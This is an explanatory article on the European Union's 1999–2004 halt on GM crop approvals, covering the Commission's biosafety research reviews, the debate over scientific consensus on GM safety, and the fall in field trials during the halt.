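# Biosafety research during the European Union's halt on GM crop approvals, 1999–2004, and what it changed

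## How the European halt on GM crop approvals began and ended

From late 1998 until May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, which are crops whose genetic material breeders have altered in the laboratory by inserting genes or changing existing ones. Approvals stopped because too many governments withheld their votes and the European Commission, the EU's executive, did not use its power to decide without them, though no law forbade approval. Over the same years, the Commission and several national governments paid for large programmes of biosafety research into whether GM organisms harm people, animals or the environment, and how to detect or contain them. According to the summaries of that research, genetic modification itself posed no greater risk than conventional breeding.

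### Two traits and a comparator

Most of the European dispute concerned two traits. A Bt crop carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes it produce a protein toxic to certain insects. The maize line Bt11 produces the protein Cry1Ab, which targets the European corn borer and the corn earworm, according to LabMedica's *Europe Allows Sale of Genetically Modified Corn* (2004). A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a weedkiller, usually glyphosate or glufosinate, so a farmer can spray the whole field to kill weeds while the crop is growing. People worry that the Bt toxin might harm other species, while their concerns about herbicide tolerance are mostly about the weeds, the animals that live off them, and the crop's wild relatives, which might pick up the gene.

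These traits dominated the approved crops. A Commission fact sheet of July 2002, reprinted by SeedQuest (2002), lists eighteen products approved since 1992. Seven are vaccines, carnations and a kit for finding antibiotics in milk. The other eleven are field crops (maize, oilseed rape, soya, tobacco and chicory), of which eight only tolerate a herbicide, one only makes a Bt toxin, and two, both maize lines, do both.

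The legal category of genetically modified organism (GMO) covers more than crops, which is why vaccines appear on the list. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), the law in force when the halt began, defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". The definition depended on how the change was made. The Directive exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seed to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, although the effects on its genes are often unpredictable.

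Assessors judge the safety of a GM plant by looking for differences between it and a comparator, the non-GM plant as closely related to it as possible. They need this baseline because ordinary crops also contain natural toxins and allergens, and their composition changes with variety, soil and weather. Under the Directive, a company's application had to compare its organism with the parent for any capacity to cause disease, and report any competitive advantage over the unmodified plant in the wild. Assessors therefore decide only whether the GM plant is "as safe as" the ordinary crop. When researchers find no difference, the value of that null result depends on how large a difference they could have detected. With ten animals in each group, they will miss a small effect that they would detect with a thousand.

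### From application to decision

For a field trial, a developer needed consent only from the country where the trial would take place. That country's authority had 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for further information or consulting the public. Other member states could comment but not vote.

Sale was another matter, since a single consent opened the market of the whole EU. The procedure ran like this:

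1. The company applied to the authority of the member state where it meant to sell first. The dossier had to contain a risk assessment, results from earlier releases, and proposed conditions of use and labelling. Within 90 days the authority either rejected it or sent it to the Commission with a favourable opinion.
2. The Commission passed the dossier to the other member states, which had 60 days to object and had to give reasons. If none did, the first authority gave its consent and the company could sell throughout the EU.
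3. If a state objected and the authorities could not settle the matter among themselves, the decision moved to EU level. The Commission then asked one of its scientific committees, made up of independent experts, for an opinion. The 1990 law did not oblige it to ask; the law that replaced it did.
4. After a favourable opinion the Commission put a draft decision to a committee of member-state representatives. Approval took a qualified majority, a weighted one in which larger states have more votes.
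5. Without that majority the draft went to the Council, where ministers of the member states vote, again by qualified majority.
6. If the ministers had not acted within three months, the Commission adopted its own proposal.

A government that disliked the result had only one remedy left, a safeguard ban, which provisionally prohibited an approved product on its own territory. The government needed justifiable reasons to think the product was a risk, and the EU was supposed to rule on the ban within three months.

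MON 810, a Bt maize from the American company Monsanto, went through the procedure just before the halt. Monsanto applied in France, with the backing of the French authorities. According to Commission data reproduced by the French Sénat, the dossier reached the Commission in May 1996 and other states had until August to object. Several did, and Monsanto then changed its labelling plan so that every seed bag would state that the maize was genetically modified. On 10 February 1998, the Scientific Committee on Plants concluded that it saw no reason to expect adverse effects on health or the environment. The member states' representatives agreed, and the European Commission approved the maize in its *Commission Decision of 22 April 1998* (1998), almost two years after receiving the dossier.

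Read literally, the three-month rule meant that a minority of governments could not block a crop permanently. They could delay it in the committee and again in the Council, but then the Commission had to act. The halt could therefore last more than five years only if the Commission held off acting while governments resisted.

### The declarations of June 1999

Accounts of when the halt began differ by several months, depending on whether they count from the last approval of a GM food or feed crop or from the last GM approval of any kind. The last food and feed crops the Commission approved before the halt were three maize lines and an oilseed rape, on 22 April 1998. The last approvals of any kind came on 20 October 1998 and were for carnations, some with a new flower colour and some with a longer vase life, according to the list in biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework on biosafety*. The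 Dutch authority gave consent by itself because no other state had objected. Official chronologies usually start from the October date, but the political deadlock over crops was older. In June 1999 a Commission spokesman told The Independent that reaching a qualified majority had been impossible for the past year, with eleven applications waiting.

That month the environment ministers of the fifteen member states met in Luxembourg to revise the 1990 Directive. France and Greece wanted a formal moratorium. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reported that the other states refused. There was also no obvious legal way to declare one. The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told the press that it would be a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOS*, 1999).

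The ministers instead issued two declarations. The Danish parliament kept the full text, which appears in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg signed the stronger one. They asked the Commission to propose rules "ensuring labelling and traceability" of GMOs and products derived from them (traceability means that each firm in the supply chain records where such goods came from and where they went). Until the EU adopted those rules, the five said they would take steps to have new authorisations for growing and marketing suspended. They had enough votes to do this, since they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council at the time and 26 were enough to block.

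The second declaration came from Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Some lists omit Spain, including the one in edie's news report from the time, *EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations*. But Spain appears in the text of the declaration, which is the better authority. Ireland, Portugal and the United Kingdom joined neither group.

The two texts set different conditions for ending the halt. The seven governments promised to let no GMO onto the market without a demonstration that it harmed neither people's health nor the environment. This safety condition was loose, because they did not say what demonstration would satisfy them or who would judge it, and the scientific committees had been issuing favourable opinions all along. The five governments whose votes made the halt effective also wanted risk assessment to be tighter and better suited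 to European ecosystems, and they spoke of restoring public and market confidence. But their stated condition for ending the halt was the adoption of labelling and traceability rules, which no feeding trial or field experiment could have satisfied.

The queue of applications fits this reading. Twelve were pending under the Directive in October 2001. According to the Commission's list in SeedQuest, ten of them already had a favourable opinion from the scientific committee, six dating from 1998 and four from 2000. Several governments probably distrusted the assessment rules, and so had little reason to be persuaded by opinions given under them. If so, more evidence of the same kind would not have cleared the queue.

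### A condition that kept growing

The Commission never accepted that the standstill was lawful. In mid-2000 the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said there was "no legal basis" for it and added that companies could take the Commission to court for failing in its responsibilities, according to BioWorld. She planned to restart approvals by giving the reluctant governments the stricter law they had asked for.

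Member states then added conditions for ending the halt. The Canadian government, whose farmers grew several of the blocked rape varieties, recorded these demands in a *Chronology*. In July 2000 the environment ministers supported continuing the halt until the Commission had prepared its labelling and traceability proposals. The Commission published them a year later, but in October 2001 eight member states said the rules had to be in operation first. A stricter revised directive took effect in October 2002, but the halt continued. That December Denmark also asked for a law on liability for environmental damage. In January 2003 nine states refused to approve any GM seed for planting until there were rules on coexistence, which means growing GM and non-GM crops in one region while keeping their mixing below a legal threshold. Wallström expected some of them to "move the goal posts and find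 another obstacle". Liability and coexistence are real problems that farmers had reason to care about, but neither demand was for a safety finding.

Much of the existing trade and research continued during the halt. Products already approved stayed legal, except where national safeguard bans applied. Six governments had nine such bans in force by mid-2002. Companies could still import GM soya, approved for import and processing in 1996, and Bt11 maize grain, which was used in animal feed, oil, syrup and soft drinks. National authorities could still approve field trials, and the Commission went on funding research. Some new GM foods also reached the market, because the Novel Foods Regulation of 1997 had a simplified procedure for foods made from GMOs but no longer containing them. If such a food was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one in composition, nutrition and use, the company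 only had to notify the Commission. In October 1999, four months after the declarations, companies used this procedure for refined oil from three GM rape types. The oil could then be sold in Europe, although the seed was still awaiting approval under the Directive and could not be planted there.

### Sweet corn, May 2004

The halt ended with Bt11 sweet corn, a version of the maize whose grain the EU had been importing since 1998. In February 1999 the Swiss company Novartis, whose seed business later became part of Syngenta, asked the Netherlands for permission to sell the sweet corn as food. The application fell under the Novel Foods Regulation, whose steps are much like those of the Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004) sets out the application's history. Dutch assessors judged the corn as safe as conventional sweet corn in May 2000. In April 2002,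 after considering other states' objections, including questions about toxicity studies, the Scientific Committee on Food reached the same conclusion. The application then waited for the labelling and traceability regulations, which the Council adopted in July 2003 and which applied from 18 April 2004.

By the wording of June 1999, adoption of those rules should have released the five. It changed rather little. In December 2003 the committee of member states failed to reach a majority on Bt11, and on 26 April 2004, eight days after the new rules took effect, the agriculture ministers failed too. A Commission press release, reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004), records who voted how:

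| Vote on Bt11 sweet corn, 26 April 2004 | Member states |
|---|---|
| In favour | Finland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Against | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal |
| Abstained | Belgium, Germany, Spain |

After weighting, that came to 35 votes in favour, and approval needed 62. Of the five governments that had made labelling and traceability rules their condition for new approvals, only Italy's voted yes once the rules were in place. France's food safety agency had raised concerns about Bt11 the previous November, which gave the French government a scientific argument against approval, but the Commission replied that the concerns contained nothing new. Whatever each government's reasons, meeting the condition mainly changed what the Commission was willing to do. With the promised laws in force, it was ready to act as the three-month rule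 had always provided, and on 19 May 2004 it approved the corn without the ministers' agreement.

David Byrne, the commissioner for health and consumer protection, said that food safety was no longer the issue and called the matter "a question of consumer choice". The approval ran for ten years and covered fresh or canned corn grown outside the EU, with a label reading "genetically modified sweet maize". The head of the industry association EuropaBio told Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*, "It is a step forward, but not really a very big one." European farmers still could not plant the corn. The next GM crop the EU cleared for cultivation was a starch potato, in March 2010.

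The halt began without a finding of harm, and ministers had still not accepted a finding of safety when it ended. Publicly funded scientists produced a great deal of evidence during the halt. Did that evidence change how the EU regulated GM crops, or what Europeans were willing to accept after public support had fallen in the late 1990s?

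## What the Commission's two reviews of its research concluded

The European Commission summed up its research on GM safety in two books. The first came out in October 2001, in the middle of the halt, and covered projects from 1985 to 2000. The second followed in 2010, six years after the halt ended, and covered the decade from 2001.

Both books are a good record of what the Commission funded and what the project teams thought they had found. In the second, the teams describe their own work, senior scientists introduce the chapters, and the editors draw a general conclusion. Neither book is a systematic review, in which researchers look for every study on a question and weigh each one by its quality. The books are a weaker guide to the evidence as a whole, because they leave out most other people's studies and because a funder wants to show that it spent its money well. Philippe Busquin,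 the research commissioner in 2001, was fairly open about this. In his introduction to the first book, he wrote that its main purpose was to demonstrate how the Commission had tackled a lack of knowledge, according to *Commission presents GMO research projects*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service.

### The 2001 review and the round table

The first book, the European Commission's *EC-sponsored research on safety of genetically modified organisms*, covered 81 projects, which involved over 400 research teams and received about €70 million from the EU. It included every project aimed at GMO safety and a few others that were relevant to it but had a different main purpose. Its eight chapters dealt with plants, plant microbes, biological pest control, food, the clean-up of polluted ground, research tools, fish and vaccines. Much of the book therefore had little to do with the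 crops that governments were blocking.

The halt also did not prompt most of the work, since the first projects began thirteen years before approvals stopped. Biofortified's *15 years, 81 projects, 400 teams and €70 million all about GMOs* (2010) reproduces the food chapter's list of twelve projects, with contract numbers, and seven of these belong to programmes from before the halt. The other five have contract numbers from 1999. They started in February or March 2000 and ran until 2003 or 2004, so they had been running for only about a year and a half when the Commission's review appeared.

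The Commission announced the main conclusion in a press release, which SeedQuest reprinted as *Launch of a European Round Table on GMO Safety* (2001). It said research had found GM crops to pose no new dangers to people or nature, apart from "the usual uncertainties of conventional plant breeding". It suggested that more precise technology and closer regulation "probably make them even safer than conventional plants and foods".

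This conclusion applied to the GM plants and products "so far developed and marketed", after the usual risk assessment. These were a selected group, because companies and regulators had already had the chance to drop the bad ones. The Commission gave regulation part of the credit for their safety, so its conclusion is a poor argument for regulating GM crops less. The Commission also relied on monitoring to detect unforeseen environmental damage. Member states had a monitoring programme for Bt maize, but the revised Directive's general monitoring rules did not take effect until a year later. FoodNavigator's *Biotech foods safe, EU report declares* (2001) mentioned both the regulation and the monitoring, but its headline mentioned only safety.

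The Commission launched the book in Brussels on 9 October 2001, together with a round table where biosafety researchers met consumer organisations, national officials and companies. According to CORDIS's *Commission establishes round table on GMO safety*, the participants were to hold one workshop on the environment and one on human and animal health before a joint session. Both workshops dealt with Bt maize, which the EU had approved for cultivation in January 1997. Bt maize was a sensible choice because scientists had studied it closely, and Spanish farmers were growing it while Austria, Italy and Luxembourg had banned it.

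Phil Dale, a plant scientist at Britain's John Innes institute, reported the results, according to CORDIS's *EU round table dialogue aims to bridge GMO debate 'extremes'*. He said the only adverse evidence from many millions of hectares of Bt maize was an effect on monarch butterflies, which he thought farmers could easily remedy. Researchers were still studying the Bt protein that stays in the soil long after harvest, but had found no harm so far. Dale also reported a discussion of GM pollen and seed getting into organic crops. The organic movement wanted no mixing at all, which he considered impossible to guarantee. "This is not about safety," he said, because the aim was to sell consumers what they believed they were buying. Busquin complained at the same event that evidence of no harm rarely reached the public, and that moratoria were "out of sync" with the real risks and opportunities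 of biotechnology.

A week later, on 16 October, the Commission asked for approvals to resume before the labelling and traceability laws were in operation, which it then expected to happen in 2003. Several governments refused again, still insisting that the new laws come first. CORDIS reported that Germany's agriculture minister called the proposal "incomprehensible and groundless" in a letter to the Commission. One week is too short to judge whether the book on 81 projects had persuaded anybody.

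### What the fifty later projects were for

The second book, the European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010), covered 50 projects involving more than 400 research groups and about €200 million in grants. It put the Commission's total spending on GMO safety research since 1982 at more than €300 million, and listed totals of more than 130 projects and more than 500 independent research groups over 25 years.

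These totals are slightly imprecise. The two books list 131 projects between them, but the five food projects of 2000 appear in both. The two budgets add up to about €270 million, and the editors do not break down the rest of the stated total.

A bigger difficulty is that many of the fifty projects did not test safety. Sorted by their titles and stated aims, they divide roughly as follows:

| Main purpose | Projects | Examples |
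|---|---|---|
| Looking for harm to health or the environment, or for the spread of genes | 13 | Bt crops and insects other than the target pest; gene flow from lettuce and chicory; gene transfer to gut bacteria |
| Working out how to assess the safety of food | 7 | Rat-feeding methods; chemical profiling of GM plants |
| Detecting, containing or separating GM crops | 6 | DNA tests for food; the coexistence projects SIGMEA and Co-Extra |
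| Developing new crops, microbes, materials or fuels, or the science behind them | 17 | Rice that resists fungus; poplars for energy; new sources of rubber |
| Communication and public opinion | 7 | Information networks; the 2010 Eurobarometer survey |

About a quarter of the projects mainly looked for harm or for escaping genes. Adding the work on food assessment, some of which included animal tests, brings the share to two fifths. A few projects could go in a different row, since teams developing a new microbe often also checked its effects on the soil. The project entries do not give budgets, so these counts do not show how the €200 million was divided.

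The chapter titles do little to show what each project was for. The chapter on environmental impacts in the European Commission's second book includes a project to breed wheat that needs less nitrogen fertiliser. The team found the inserted genes hard to control, and somebody destroyed its field trial in Spain in July 2004. The project was plant breeding with an environmental aim, and it provides little evidence on whether GM wheat is safe.

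Many of the fifty projects would probably have gone ahead without the halt. The rubber and biofuel projects had no obvious connection with it. The team developing rat-feeding methods was responding to advice that the EU's Scientific Committee on Food gave in 1997, before approvals stopped. The detection projects had the closest link to the halt, because inspectors needed to measure how much GM material a food contained to enforce the labelling rules that the five governments had demanded. One team began developing such tests in February 2000, and its methods became a foundation for the later European network of GMO laboratories. If any of the research helped to end the halt, it was more likely the detection work than the safety tests.

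The halt also hindered some research. One group studying soil bacteria that help roots grow tested the ordinary strains in fields but kept the modified ones in the greenhouse. It cited the EU moratorium, although the halt had never formally covered field trials. A potato project could not get permits to release a weakened form of a plant disease. Activists then destroyed its field of GM potatoes in the Netherlands, though the researchers saved part of the data.

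### What "not per se more risky" means

According to its editors, the 2010 book's main conclusion was that biotechnology, including genetic modification, is "not per se more risky" than older methods such as conventional plant breeding.

"Per se" means "in itself". The claim is that inserting genes in a laboratory does not by itself make a plant more dangerous than crossing or other conventional breeding does. The 2001 claim, by contrast, concerned plants that had already passed a risk assessment. To test the claim about the technique, researchers have to compare ways of making plants, because a trial of one GM maize against its comparator gives evidence only about that maize.

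A few projects in the European Commission's book did so. The GMOCARE team measured nutrients, toxins and other compounds in more than 135 GM lines, mainly potatoes, tomatoes and the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis*. Using standard chemical analysis, it found no significant unintended effects from particular inserted genes. Some lines differed from the ordinary plant, but so did control plants that had gone through the same laboratory process without the gene of interest, and plants that had only been regrown from tissue. Some of these differences therefore came from growing whole plants out of cells, which is also done without genetic modification. Another team compared strains of a cheese-making bacterium, and its results suggested that molecular methods caused fewer unexpected changes in gene activity than classical ones.

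This is useful support for the claim, but there isn't much of it. The GMOCARE team also reported that inserting genes could cause unintended effects that the next generation seemed to inherit. This finding is compatible with "no more risky than conventional breeding", since conventional breeding also causes unintended changes, but it would not support "no risk".

The conclusion also does not mean that every GM plant is safe, since genetic modification can produce a harmful food if someone inserts a harmful gene. The same European Commission volume describes a GM rice containing a kidney-bean protein that is toxic to mammals. Researchers made the rice to check whether a rat-feeding test would detect the toxin, and it did.

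The risks of a GM crop also depend on where it is grown. A team working on GM potatoes for the Andes, where about 130 wild potato species grow in Peru and Bolivia, found no harm to soil life from the inserted gene, but did find that cultivated potatoes cross with their wild relatives in the field. It therefore advised farmers to plant only male-sterile GM varieties, which make no working pollen, until scientists had studied what the gene would do in wild plants. The same potato might not need this restriction where no wild relatives grow.

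Developers often insert a gene for antibiotic resistance along with the useful one, so that they can pick out the cells that have taken up the new DNA. People worried that bacteria in the mouth or gut might acquire this gene. Researchers estimated that about three in a billion bacteria would take it up from unprocessed GM potato in a worst-case laboratory model of the mouth, where the bacteria already carried matching DNA. They expected the rate to be vastly lower without the matching DNA. A network of food-safety scientists considered the risk negligible but still recommended caution. It sorted the resistance genes into three groups, according to how common they already were in nature and how much doctors needed the antibiotic, and accepted the continued use of some of them.

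In China, a project on Bt cotton found no significant effects on whiteflies, aphids and several other groups the toxin does not target, and it found more kinds of spider in Bt fields than in ordinary ones. The researchers were concerned that the bollworm, the caterpillar Bt cotton is meant to kill, would evolve resistance, because Bt cotton already covered all the cotton land in the north-east. This risk comes from the farming practice of planting the same defence everywhere, so a safety test of a single plant would not reveal it.

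Many of the null results also came with warnings that the general conclusion leaves out. One team grew Bt versions of maize, potato, oilseed rape and aubergine for two or three seasons each and counted the insects and spiders. It found very few negative effects, although the Bt maize plots had less diversity in the third season. The researchers warned that their work might miss small differences, or ones that only appear after several generations. They wrote that the amount of further testing needed depended on how much certainty people wanted.

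Three editors, Ioannis Economidis, Danuta Cichocka and Jens Högel, put their names to the main conclusion of the European Commission's book. The book's legal notice makes the views in it "the sole responsibility of the authors", so quoting the conclusion as an official EU finding goes further than the notice allows. But the Commission itself announced in its press release, reprinted as WiredGov's *Commission publishes compendium of results of EU-funded research on genetically modified crops*, that there was "no scientific evidence associating GMOs with higher risks" than conventional plants and organisms. This is a weaker statement than the editors' conclusion, because evidence can be missing when a risk does not exist or when nobody has looked hard enough. In the same release, the new research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, also asked for "strong safeguards".

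Marc Van Montagu, a pioneer of plant genetic engineering, wrote the essay that opens the book's chapter on environmental risk. "Science can certify the existence of danger, but not its absence," he wrote, which is a fair warning about null results. He also hoped that robust data would "disarm the detractors." Readers who already distrusted the Commission on GM crops would probably have noticed that the essay was by an advocate of the technology.

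### The quarrel over consensus

Supporters of GM crops used the second book as proof that scientists agreed the crops were safe. Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues (2015) disputed this in *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, arguing that the evidence was too scarce and too contradictory to call GMOs in general either safe or unsafe. More than 300 people with doctorates or equivalent qualifications had signed their statement by December 2013.

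They devoted one of their seven points to the Commission's book. They wrote that the book contained no long-term feeding studies that could show GM food to be safe, and that its main work on food safety was meant to develop test methods. They counted five published animal studies from that work. None used a food that was on sale, none lasted longer than 90 days, and all found some difference between the animals that ate GM food and the others.

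Much of this is right. The rice lines were experimental, and the team's stated aim was to develop a testing procedure. The point about differences is weaker, because one of the rice lines contained the bean toxin, and the test would have failed if the rats had shown no effect. Hilbeck and colleagues also treat the book as a single "EU research project" and conclude that it offers no evidence for broad claims about GM crops. They overlook the environmental studies, which included Bt maize types already on the market and do provide evidence, though not enough to justify a broad claim.

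The critics also complained that companies control access to their seeds and can restrict what independent researchers publish. The European Commission's own book partly supports them. The team that developed DNA tests asked biotechnology companies and others for the genetic sequences of their crops, mostly without success. It then worked out the inserted DNA of eleven GM lines from whatever material it could find. About half of the results conflicted with what the companies had told regulators. The corrected maps were useful to risk assessors. Nobody found that the errors had harmed anyone, but they are a good reason for scientists outside the companies to check the companies' work.

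Some of the other arguments that Hilbeck and colleagues make are weaker than they suggest. They cite the Cartagena Protocol, a biosafety treaty with 166 member governments at the time, as a sign that the world recognises the risks of GM crops. The treaty lets governments take precautions and assess each organism separately, but a government can want that and still believe that genetic modification is no riskier than ordinary breeding. They also cite a survey of 62 life scientists, in which those with industry money or training in molecular biology tended to see no special risks, while publicly funded scientists and ecologists were more doubtful. The survey helps explain why the experts disagreed, but it does not show which of them were right.

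The plant scientist Kevin Folta (2015) quickly replied in *We Declare No Consensus!*. He pointed to the US National Academy of Sciences, the American Medical Association and dozens of other bodies which, he wrote, had found GM crops no riskier than conventional breeding. He also attacked the critics for publicly opposing the technology, which does not answer their arguments. The critics had cited the American Medical Association too, quoting its scientific council on "a small potential for adverse events" from GM food. Both claims can be true, because new conventional varieties also carry a small potential for adverse events.

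In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine gave a much fuller answer in *Genetically Engineered Crops*. Their committee reviewed some 900 publications, including studies that critics had put forward, and found no substantiated evidence that foods from the GM crops then on sale were less safe than other foods. It also addressed one of the critics' better points, that nobody had studied the health of people who ate GM food. The committee compared long-term disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten such food since the 1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where they had eaten far less. It found no pattern that pointed to GM food. Such a comparison could easily miss a small effect, because diets and health care differ in many other ways, and the committee acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect.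 It considered resistant weeds and insects a serious problem for farmers. It also recommended that regulators judge new plants by their traits and hazards instead of by the method used to make them.

A year later the Dutch public health institute RIVM (2017) had a consultancy review what environmental risk assessors knew about GM plants and gene therapy. A vast amount of data had accumulated, but some topics might still lack enough high-quality data.

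The critics have the weaker case on whether the technique itself is dangerous. The large reviews found no special danger in it, and the critics did not claim to have found one. They had a stronger case when they objected to inferring "GM food is safe" from "not per se more risky", which the 2010 book does not justify. Much of the dispute arose because people were answering different questions.

Yann Devos, who worked on GMOs at the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, argued with his co-authors that disagreement about the risks of GM crops is mainly a dispute over values, which the natural sciences cannot resolve. They wrote that scientific uncertainty was only "supposedly" blocking decisions on growing the crops. Devos had some reason to look for the cause outside science, since governments kept setting aside his agency's favourable opinions. But if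 he was right, a third review of research projects would not have changed many votes.

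## What field-trial registers show about research during the halt

Field trials stayed legal throughout the halt, so companies and institutes could keep testing crops that the EU was not approving for sale. But applications for trials fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001, and the Commission attributed much of the fall to the halt. The EU's register of trials is the best record of this fall, though it shows who stopped applying more clearly than why they stopped.

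### The register and what it counts

A GM crop takes eight to twelve years to develop. After laboratory work, developers grow it in small outdoor plots to check that the inserted gene is stable, compare the plant with conventional varieties, and look for risks to health and the environment. A company needs these results before it can apply to sell the crop.

For each trial application, the national authority sent a summary to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which has kept the summaries in a database since October 1991. In *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, Lheureux and Menrad (2004) sorted the 1,687 summaries for GM plants received by February 2002 by crop, trait and applicant.

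The number of applications is a rough measure of research. Some trials might not have taken place, because the applicant withdrew or an authority refused, but Lheureux and Menrad assumed that they all did. Applications also varied in size, from a single plot for one summer to dozens of fields for several years. The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008), which follows the register up to 2007, therefore also multiplied the number of sites in each application by the number of years. Countries with many applications mostly ranked high on this measure too, so counting applications is not badly misleading.

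### Why the fall has three different sizes

Reports from 2003 put the fall in field-trial applications at 76%, 80% or 87%. The 76% figure compares 254 applications in 1998 with 61 in 2001. The 87% figure comes from Peter Mitchell's *Nature Biotechnology* article, which GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), and compares 1998 with an estimate of 33 applications for 2002. That estimate was too low, as the Commission's later study counted 56, which would make the fall 78%.

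The 80% figure looks rounded. The Fraunhofer Institute, a German research body that worked on the Commission's survey, wrote "about 80 per cent" in its announcement on CORDIS, *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*. The Commission's research news, in Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003), then applied the figure to the number of research projects, although the register does not count projects. Carrell (2003), in *mass exodus of Europe's biotech companies from GM crops*, reported in the Independent on Sunday that applications had fallen by 76% in the past year, but that fall had taken three years.

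American applications peaked at 1,141 in 2002, the year the European count was lowest. The two totals are hard to compare because American developers had to reapply every year, while a European application could cover several years. But that difference does not explain why the American count rose while the European count fell sharply.

### Companies stopped first

Companies developing products filed most of the applications in the register. Up to 2001, firms with more than 500 employees filed 65%, smaller firms 6%, public research institutes 12%, universities 4%, and others, such as cooperatives, the rest. According to Lheureux and Menrad, the large firms concentrated on maize, oilseed rape and sugar beet, while public institutes and universities tested many kinds of plants, including fruit, trees and flowers.

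The Joint Research Centre also commissioned a survey, which used questionnaires and interviews between February and April 2002. According to a Commission press release, reprinted by Times Higher Education as *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), 39% of respondents had cancelled at least one GM project in the previous four years. In the private sector, the figure was 61%. Carrell reports that 68% of large firms had cancelled at least one project, compared with 25% of university institutes and 22% of other research institutes.

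Respondents most often blamed the unclear legal situation, followed by low public acceptance and an uncertain market. About 22% gave the legal situation as their main reason, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. Public bodies tended instead to cite a lack of money and doubts about whether the science would work. GMWatch's copy of the Mitchell article suggests that political hostility had affected the grants, which is plausible, but research groups run short of money for many reasons.

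The survey is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. A firm that dropped one project out of fifty counted the same as one that closed its whole department. Companies also abandon projects in ordinary times, and it is hard to say how many of these cancellations were unusual without knowing how often companies cancelled projects before 1998.

The Commission said in 2003 that large companies had moved research and trials abroad and that smaller ones had given up innovative plant biotechnology. Joyce Tait, who studied innovation at Edinburgh University, also saw early-stage research moving overseas. Both were well placed to know, but neither gave a count of the projects or jobs that moved. One clearer case came later, when the French seed company Limagrain threatened in 2007 to end its GM research in France if activists kept destroying crops, and then moved its trials out of the European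 market.

Public research seems to have held up better than company research during the halt. Institutes and universities filed an average of about 27 applications a year up to 2001. In 2003 they filed roughly thirty, around half of a total below 70. They may have filed more than that in the peak years, but the European Commission's study gives no breakdown for those years. In 2007 they filed only about seventeen, or 15% of 111 applications, while large companies filed almost 80%. If these figures are right, public trials declined mainly after the halt ended, just as companies were coming back. Possible explanations given in the study are the cost of applying and monitoring under the new directive, the cost of vandalism, and a shift of scientific interest.

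### Destroyed trials

Activists had begun destroying trials before the halt. In June 1997, members of the Confédération paysanne, a radical farmers' union, and environmental activists wrecked a Monsanto rapeseed trial in France. In June 1999, the month of the ministers' declarations, attackers turned to public research. They destroyed a rapeseed trial run by INRA, the national farm research institute, and rice in a closed greenhouse at CIRAD, which does research for tropical farming. In March 2001, a Paris court ordered the agriculture ministry to list the municipalities that had hosted trials. According to Kuntz (2014), in *The GMO case in France*, the ministry published trial locations from then on, which allowed activists to find them. He counts 25 French trials destroyed in the summer of 2003.

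Kuntz, a plant scientist in a French public laboratory and a strong critic of the activists, also compiled a list of attacks on academic and government research, which he published in 2012. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reported in *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) that an earlier version covered more than 70 attacks in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, most of them on field tests meant to assess safety. The list extends well beyond the years of the halt and leaves out attacks on company trials.

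*Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* (Doherty and Hayes, 2011), a comparison of British and French protest, reports damage at forty small British trial sites by the end of 1998 and at seventy more in 1999. French scientists estimated that activists destroyed half of the country's trials in the summer of 2003. In Britain, the charity Sense About Science collected reports of 28 attacks on basic plant research between January 1999 and April 2003, and of 52 more on the government's farm-scale safety trials. Activists claimed a higher total for the farm-scale trials, 91 of 476 sites. Small trials suffered most, because a few people with garden shears could destroy one. Times Higher Education reported that scientists had to write off the work in nine out of ten attacks on basic research.

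Some of these trials were meant to answer opponents' questions about safety. Many activists had other objections, so destroying the trials was not inconsistent for them. At a French public debate in 2002, Bruno Rebelle of Greenpeace said "We are not afraid of GMOs" and explained that they belonged to a kind of society his organisation did not want. A trial that found no harm would not have answered that objection. Scientists were also divided. Some 1,400 French researchers signed a petition against the destruction in 2003, but 700 had already signed one supporting José Bové, the best-known of the activists. The earlier petition called the sabotage a way of applying the precautionary principle, according to Times Higher Education's *French researchers call for an end to GM crop sabotage*.

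The Commission responded in April 2002 to the destruction of an authorised trial of GM rape at Aalst in Belgium. Busquin, the research commissioner, blamed "ignorance and prejudice" and said such research was needed to overcome suspicion about the crops. The statement, reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin* (2002), reported 88 applications for 2001, including those for organisms other than plants. It called for dialogue and announced the second meeting of the round table on GM safety for the next day, but offered no protection for the sites.

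### How much of the fall did the halt cause?

Lheureux and Menrad write in their abstract that the fall was "mainly due" to the halt. In the body of the article, they more cautiously attribute it to both the halt and the public's rejection of GM crops.

The halt probably contributed to the decline in field trials. A company pays for a trial because it hopes to sell the crop, so it has less reason to pay when governments are blocking approval. That would explain why companies cut back more than public institutes. The American figures also fit this explanation, since they make a worldwide loss of interest unlikely. Company mergers are a poor explanation for the same reason. When Novartis and AstraZeneca combined their farm businesses into Syngenta in 2000, for example, the new company may well have dropped some overlapping projects, but such mergers affected American research too.

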